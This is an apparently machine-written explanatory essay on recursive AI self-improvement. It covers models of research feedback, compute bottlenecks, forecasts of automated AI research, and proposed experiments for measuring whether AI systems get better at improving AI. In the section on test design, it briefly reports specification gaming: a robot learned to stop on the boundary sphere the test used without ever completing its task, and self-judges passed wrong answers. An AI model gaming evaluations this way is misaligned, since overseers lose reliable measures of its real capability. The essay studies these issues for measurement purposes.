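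Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave a few months earlier. If the index rose by less than about four and a half points during that doubling, the increase was fast enough to pass the 15% threshold. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speed-up isn't the same as the company's.

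The main result also has problems. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

### If AI did all the research

Some models avoid estimating *e* by assuming that AI has already taken over the research. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. That makes *e* × *c* equal to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research, *r*, is above 1.

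Forethought, a research organisation, has published two estimates of *r*. One is a range from 1 to 4, and the other, based on the history of computer vision, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these alongside other estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Small differences in *r* can change whether progress speeds up or slows down. If parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last when *r* is 1.2, and about 15% more when *r* is 0.83.

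Tadepalli objects that these models let enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one. Nobody thinks that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits progress into two parts, both of which have to improve fast enough. The first is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the people doing the remaining tasks slow overall progress. The second is how much work each chip gets through on the tasks AI can do. If that grows too slowly, a fixed number of chips is spread thinly over more and more tasks.

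Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training computation, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, which is well above 1, but only 1.07 for work per chip.

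Both returns are above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree. Work per chip is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a sturdier result. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and for training the next model, so it can't show whether a shortage of those chips would stop the process.

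### Spurts and narrow progress

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computation, half on a process that AI is good at improving and half on one that it isn't. Making the first half ten times more efficient cuts the total to 55, and eliminating that half entirely cuts it only to 50. Progress speeds up for a while, then stops once efficiency has doubled. Some processes also have low ceilings. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, improving the program can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary speedups are likely, because AI helps much more with some parts of training than with others.

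A temporary speedup in AI progress can look like the start of a lasting acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration therefore came largely from one change of method. METR's comparison starts later, in October 2025, but a single good idea could still account for part of what it found.

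The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, so it would continue even if AI barely improved at medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, because the results of tasks such as speeding up code are easy to check. A system that improved only in this way would surpass people at designing AI without being human-level in the sense used here. It might then discover a method that made AI better at learning everything else, but that doesn't follow from the model.

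### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to AI research:

reproduction number = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. *χ* is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. As with the elasticities, improvements amplify each other if the number is above 1.

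Burtsev's version is better for showing how a loop can cross the threshold and return. In one scenario, *a* is 3 and ability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of what current methods could achieve:

| Ability | Share of gain that survives | How quickly research gets harder | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 (human level) | 99% | 4 | 0.74 |
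| 0.8 (superintelligence) | almost 100% | 10 | 0.30 |

The number rises at first because labs get better at using what AI produces. It then falls because the easy discoveries run out, and drops back below 1 well before the system reaches human level. A new research paradigm could raise the limit and start another such episode.

Progress continues even when the number is below 1. With no feedback, Burtsev's simulated system takes 24 years to reach human level and 96 to reach superintelligence. With *a* at 0.5, the number never reaches 1, but the system still reaches superintelligence after 74 years. With *a* at 3, it takes 13 years to reach human level and 25 to reach superintelligence, and with *a* at 15 it takes 4.5 and 5. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different patterns, and nobody has measured any of the three quantities, so these times aren't predictions.

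The model can also be applied to the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether gains stay within one system or spread to others. Two labs could each have a reproduction number of 0.8, too low for either to sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. An industry can therefore sustain acceleration even when no lab in it could do so alone, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's, in which a single system leaves the rest behind.

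### Chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If chips are the limit, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looks for evidence in how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between salaries and computation from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The more the companies shifted from people to chips in response, the more easily one must be able to replace the other.

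The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of chips to researchers rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, adding researchers helps less and less, and an explosion would require research to be already accelerating with a constant number of researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

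The estimate of how easily researchers can replace chips was 2.58 when it was based on raw computation. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as big as the leading models, which have grown enormously. Counting experiments of that size instead gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that researchers can't replace chips at all.

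So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of the computation for research and development and final training runs used 10%. A fixed ratio also means that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

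The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. If AI could learn as much from an experiment a tenth the size, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

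The supply of chips also needn't stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this can make AI progress accelerate even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone. But this second loop depends on factories, power stations and customers, so it would be slower than the research loop. It can also meet political resistance. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

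### Scale and data

Past gains in efficiency may have depended on growing computing power. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from small models one at a time. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the innovations together produced only 7.9, which gives reason to doubt Turchin's assumption that many small improvements multiply.

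Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow. The bigger one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer's advantage is 352-fold. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which added another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

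This matters because self-sustaining acceleration assumes that computing power has stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training computation. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability, and raising it any further does nothing until someone buys more chips. An AI could keep inventing better algorithms and have no machine big enough to benefit from them.

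The evidence for this is only suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered a similar effect and found it negligible, although that analysis fitted curves to published results instead of running controlled experiments. A good reply is also that researchers developed algorithms for large models because their models were getting larger, so they had little reason to look for methods that would get more out of a fixed number of chips. An AI that couldn't get more chips would have a strong reason to look for them, and we don't know how much it would find.

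The argument about data is similar. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering rubbish out of web pages, happen only once. But later training increasingly uses practice problems, which AI can help to write. The loops that generated their own maths and programming problems show that this works where a computer can check the answers. Where it can't, the loop still relies on human data, which it may not be able to replace.

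### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive, because friction grows as labs add agents and chips.

Some of the friction arises because agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During Lambert's doctorate, many people were excited about programs that would design neural networks automatically, but these programs never changed researchers' jobs.

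Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When 90% of the work can be split among agents, 30 agents make it 7.7 times as fast and 300 agents make it 9.7 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 10 times, however many agents are added. The remaining 10% needs the judgement of a few people, and very few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for their agents. Company politics slows the work further, because somebody has to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computation.

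An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, supports the point about diminishing returns. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

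The doubling at Anthropic counts against Lambert's straight line, which would have kept the old slope. It doesn't refute his argument, because Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks, where Lambert expects agents to do well, and Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The limit from Amdahl's law is also fixed only while *p* stays the same. If agents learn to choose their own tasks, *p* rises, and an increase from 90% to 99% would raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. Lambert's case therefore depends on human judgement remaining hard to automate, which was also the subject of the shadow evaluations.

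### Forecasts

Forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements or models, because they mostly combine the same data with the forecaster's judgement. They also concern different events. Burtsev cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and a later panel of 205 experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2050. Neither question was about AI speeding up its own development.

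METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) whether the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median estimate was a 20% chance, and the superforecasters' was 8%. They answered before most of the evidence from inside the labs existed. A year later, one company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

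In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. This is the personal judgement of someone with inside knowledge of a lab and a stake in it. He was forecasting full automation, not self-sustaining acceleration.

The most detailed recent forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that, unless labs deliberately slow down, by the end of 2027 a company would choose a research team made up only of AIs over the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

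METR's report on Anthropic influenced the forecasters more than anything else. From it they estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. They then extend several trends to see when each reaches the level of the best human researchers. The trend in research judgement reaches it in mid to late 2027, the trend in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated in late 2027, and the trend in self-reported productivity in mid-2028. They also filtered their simulation of AI progress to the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

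That last step is questionable. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the few runs that match a surprising measurement makes sense if the simulation is basically right and just had unlikely settings. But the surprise is also a reason to think the simulation is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't work out why its forecast was off.

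The group's forecasts have changed a lot. Its April 2025 scenario put the arrival of superintelligence in 2027. That December it moved the date to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little in August, but they jumped in November. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but swings this large suggest that the stated ranges have been too narrow.

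The blogger thezvi, who has also read METR's report, is less confident, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Much of November's shift towards earlier dates came from one report about one company, so treating each revised forecast as separate evidence would count that report several times.

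## Experiments that could settle the question

One report about one company could move those forecasts so far because hardly anyone has measured recursive gain directly. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies whose researchers describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. The researchers claimed to have made a better improver in 26 of them, but they gave the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget in only four.

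### What a test has to hold fixed

Most requirements for a good test follow from Sunehag's criterion that a system must help make a successor that is better than itself at making the next improvement. The same judge must score the system and its successor, under the same rules about what counts as work and what counts as part of the system. Because results vary from run to run, the fair measure is the smallest budget at which a set share of runs, such as 80%, succeeds. For recursive self-improvement, each system in a chain must pass this test against the one before it.

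Giving the old and new systems equal budgets requires limiting total computing power, not just the number of attempts, and limiting researchers' time separately. If the new system uses five times as much computing power per attempt, the same number of attempts gives it five times the total. Suppose the old system needs 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 hours of chip time to make some improvement, while the new one needs 40 and 3,000. The new system would speed up a lab short of researchers, but it has only replaced researchers' time with chip time.

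No generation may learn from a stronger model or receive new human data, which rules out open internet access. Small human repairs also count as outside input. In a robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, people repaired the surrounding program about twice for every change to the robot's skills that the loop accepted. The accepted changes had passed tests on fresh scenes, yet in 123 rounds the robot never completed its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the spherical boundary that the test used to judge whether it had reached an object.

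Even a judge that can't be fooled will overstate progress if its scores are also used to choose which changes to keep. Suppose a loop scores 99 proposed changes, none of which has any effect, on 50 tasks each. Each score has a standard error of about seven points. If the errors are independent, the loop will accept about four of the changes and show a gain of about 2.5 standard errors, or 18 points. The final test therefore has to use tasks that were not used to choose changes.

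The experiment should also judge answers by running code or checking proofs where the task allows it, because model judges can accept wrong answers. In one self-play study, the share of answers that a model's own judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

How much people decide is harder to track. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions, offers a five-level scale. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed, and at the next it chooses how to improve itself. Further up, it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after release. At the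 top, it keeps refining the methods it uses to improve.

The scale measures independence, so a system could reach the top level and still refine its methods badly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence on a separate scale, whose highest grade requires a revised improver to do better under controlled conditions. A test needs both scales. Researchers should state the level of independence beforehand and keep to it, because changing it partway through also changes how much people contribute. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper, places its own system at the first three levels and counts a gain as self-improvement only if a control line provides a baseline for it.

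### A generation test

The most direct experiment measures whether each generation is better than the last at improving something else:

1. System 0 builds system 1, which builds system 2, and so on up to system 5, each with the same budget. Researchers freeze a copy of each.
2. They choose a third system that took no part in this, such as a small language model with its training code.
3. Each frozen copy gets the same budget to improve the third system, in ten separate runs.
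4. Independent testers measure the results on tasks they wrote after the chain was complete.

The third system matters because some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example of two systems that both score zero, but any improver adds 0.1 to one and 0.8 to the other. If an early improver worked on the first and a later improver on the second, the later one would look eight times as good without being better.

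But a weak third system might be too easy to improve, so the researchers should repeat the test with a copy of system 5 in its place.

These invented numbers show the average points that each generation adds to the third system:

| Result | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and growing | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Positive but levelling off | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
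| Flat | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Negative | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

After one generation, the loop that will level off is ahead of the one that will keep growing. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the gap between neighbouring generations has a standard error of about 0.9 with ten runs per generation, so a single step is easy to misread. By the last step, the growing loop is adding 2.4 points and the other 0.1, a difference that ten runs should be enough to detect. The experiment probably needs at least about six generations.

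A growing result would prove recursive gain over that range, but not that the gains continue to human level. A flat result would mean the systems got better at their tasks without getting better at making improvements, at least with this loop and budget. A negative result would suggest that errors were building up from one generation to the next.

The biggest risk with real models is crediting the loop with work that people did. Researchers could check for this by rebuilding one generation without its predecessor's help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a finer version of this test, in which an improver revises itself once with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs and once with that knowledge frozen. The revised improver must also outperform the one it came from. Leaked tasks are another risk, because later models' training data may describe the improvement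 they are being tested on finding.

If each run takes 3,000 hours of chip time, as in Owen and Bye's experiment, and an hour costs $2, the 60 runs would cost $360,000. Building the chain would cost extra, and only a frontier lab could afford to build one for frontier models.

Several groups have run one step of this test. MetaRSI gave the original improver and the updated one a copy each of the same system. With the same budget, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Other results are less encouraging. AIDE²'s discovered agent scored 0.780, effectively tied with the human-designed agent at 0.782. In another of the four properly matched studies, scores from model judges rose but results on tests that run code stayed flat. Two groups compared several generations of improvers on the same starting system and found that later ones did better, but they didn't state that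 the budgets were equal.

### A weak-start ladder

To find the lowest ability from which a self-improvement loop could start, researchers would run the same loop from a series of base systems of increasing ability. A chain that begins with a capable model doesn't test weaker starting points.

Copies saved during one model's pretraining would make a good ladder, starting with the random initial weights and continuing with the model after 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 100% of its training. These copies have the same size and design, so they differ only in what they have learned. A second ladder would use six fully trained models of different sizes. Running both would help show whether any threshold depends on what a model has learned or on its size.

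Systems on every rung would get the same computing power, judge and number of rounds, then take a generation test. If the later system beat the earlier one by 0, 0, 0.1, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.4 points from the lowest rung to the highest, that would look like a threshold between the third and fourth rungs. Gains of 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.3 would suggest that weak systems improve in the same way as strong ones, only more slowly.

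Researchers should then rerun the rungs that failed with ten and a hundred times the computing budget. If that gets them started, more computing power can overcome the threshold. If it makes no difference, the threshold looks more like a limit that computing power alone can't overcome, although a thousand times the budget might still work.

The most impressive positive result would be a system from a low rung that overtakes the unimproved systems above it across many subjects and keeps improving past human level. Only the bottom rung would test whether this can happen without human text, since even 0.1% of pretraining contains a lot of human text. A system that starts there would also need some way to observe the world before it could reach human level across most intellectual work.

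This experiment is easy to get wrong. A weak system may gain several points just by learning the answer format, or it may score zero in every round because the tasks are too hard for small improvements to show. Researchers also tend to write and adjust their instructions using strong models. They should fix the design of the loop before they see any results, and include a control run with random rewards.

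The first round would have 12 rungs, with five runs each. At 500 chip-hours per run and the same price per chip-hour, it would cost about $60,000. The reruns would soon cost more, since a single run with a hundred times the chip time would cost $100,000.

The closest existing experiment is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models, as *Dalek* (2026) also notes. But three models from different families are a poor test of how self-improvement depends on capability. The self-play experiment by Cowsik and colleagues started at the lowest level of capability, but only with very small models.

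### Matched runs with and without a population

Neither of these tests shows whether a loop needs selection. The runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive didn't settle this, because they also removed the ability to reject bad edits. A fairer experiment would compare four versions:

- A population, in which any earlier agent can produce a successor.
- A single line that undoes an edit if tests show it made the agent worse.
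- A population in which the original agent makes every edit.
- The original agent, unchanged, which spends the whole budget on extra attempts at the tasks.

All four versions need the same underlying model and the same total computation, including computation used for tests. The last version is included because a simpler use of the same computation often does just as well. *Dalek* cites evidence that, with equal computation, automatic changes to an agent's scaffold don't consistently beat letting the agent reason longer or make more attempts.

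The researchers would repeat everything with a weak, a medium and a strong model. If the population's lead over the single line shrank from seven points with the weak model to four with the medium one and one with the strong one, that would support the view that selection makes up for poor judgement, and that directed improvement can take over as judgement gets better. A steady seven-point lead would suggest that variety is useful in itself. If the single line stopped improving while the population continued to improve, at every level of ability and with every budget tried, that would be good evidence against the non-evolutionary case, though only for loops of this kind.

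An agent in the single line might still use selection, either by writing ten versions of an edit and keeping the best or by running a genetic algorithm, as GPT-4 often suggested. The researchers therefore have to decide beforehand how many alternatives the agent may test. They should also report every version of the experiment they tried and abandoned, because choosing the best of ten loops is selection too. The population may also look better only because it tests more candidates and so has more chances of a lucky score. Scoring both on fresh tasks at the end would correct for this.

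Running each of four versions ten times with each of three models would take 120 runs and cost about $2.6 million at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $22,000 per run. If scores vary between runs by 2.3 points, as that system's did on Polyglot, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about one point. Nobody has run this full comparison. Seven of the 26 studies that claim a better improver compare a changing improver with a frozen one, which tests the value of letting the improver change but provides little evidence about populations.

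### Random access to newer models

At the labs, people and AI work together to improve the next model, so the useful measurement is how much a better model helps a research team. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial to measure this.

A lab would randomly assign whole teams to use its newest model or an older one for eight weeks, giving each team the same number of chips and the same allowance for running agents. Assessors who didn't know which model each team had used would then measure how much each team had reduced the computation needed to train a test model to a set level of performance.

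Suppose the newer model scores three points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the teams that use it make 30% more progress. The cube root of 1.3 is about 1.09, so each point adds about 9%. To reach the 15% threshold, three points would have to add about 52%. A larger gain would suggest that progress could speed up without more people or chips, provided the other estimates are right. A smaller gain would mean that the loop was still fading with those models, though later models might help more. Neither result would be much evidence about a weak start, or about whether AI could do the research alone.

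If results vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, the trial would need 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% gain. Detecting a 9% gain from a one-point upgrade would take about 760 teams in each group. Labs could use fewer teams if each team switched models halfway through, because they could then compare the same team's results under both models.

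A trial like this can understate or overstate the gain from a newer model. Teams share code, so those with the older model may benefit from work the newer one did, which would hide part of the gain. Researchers who recognise the newest model may work harder or rate their results more generously. Agents may also find ways to raise the score without improving the training method, so somebody has to rerun the winning changes.

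The main drawback is delay. If the new model raises output by 30%, withholding it from 80 teams of five for eight weeks loses about 960 researcher-weeks of work. Releasing each new model to teams in random order over a few weeks would lose less work.

In a related 2025 trial, METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI, and found that AI slowed them down. The trial compared AI with no AI, used models that are now old, and covered programming rather than research. Since then, most evidence has come from surveys, such as one in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

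### What labs could release

Labs could also publish some of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a list of figures that they think companies could share:

| Figure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Yearly spending on researchers, engineers, experiments and AI agents for research | How fast research effort is growing, and so the return to research |
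| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms depend on having more chips |
| Share of technical advances that came from AI | How much AI contributes to research |
| Results per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | What more AI labour is worth |

They found no public data on what labs spend to run AI for research. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and experimental chips to measure how well one replaces the other. Using AI agents as the extra staff would be cheaper. It would be almost free to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both, though their guesses would be weak evidence. Answers of 10%, 15% and 80%, respectively, would suggest that extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

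### Why one success would count for more than many failures

If a single line of systems started far below human ability, improved itself without new outside input and passed human level, that would prove non-evolutionary self-improvement can do so, however many other loops had failed. Other groups would have to repeat the result, mainly to rule out leaked tasks, hidden help and mistakes. A loop that went from weak to average, or from human level upwards, would prove only that part of the climb possible. A loop that used a population would leave the non-evolutionary case open.

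The same asymmetry appears in Sunehag's mathematics. One successful run puts an upper limit on the least work a task requires, but a lower limit has to hold for every run that could succeed, including those nobody has thought of.

The more likely a test is to succeed if this kind of self-improvement can work, the more a failure should lower our confidence that it can. Suppose we start at 50% confidence, and a good test would have a 30% chance of success if it can work. One failure would lower our confidence to 41%, and ten independent failures would lower it to about 3%. If each test had only a 1% chance, ten failures would lower it only to 47%. Decades of stalled programs on small computers are closer to the 1% case. Ten failures with the same model and the same judge aren't independent, so they count for little more than one.

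A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, which failed experiments can't do. But few real loops meet the assumptions of the theorems we have. If a loop that doesn't meet them stalls, we can't use the theorems to determine whether a different judge, a larger budget or a better starting system would have kept it improving.
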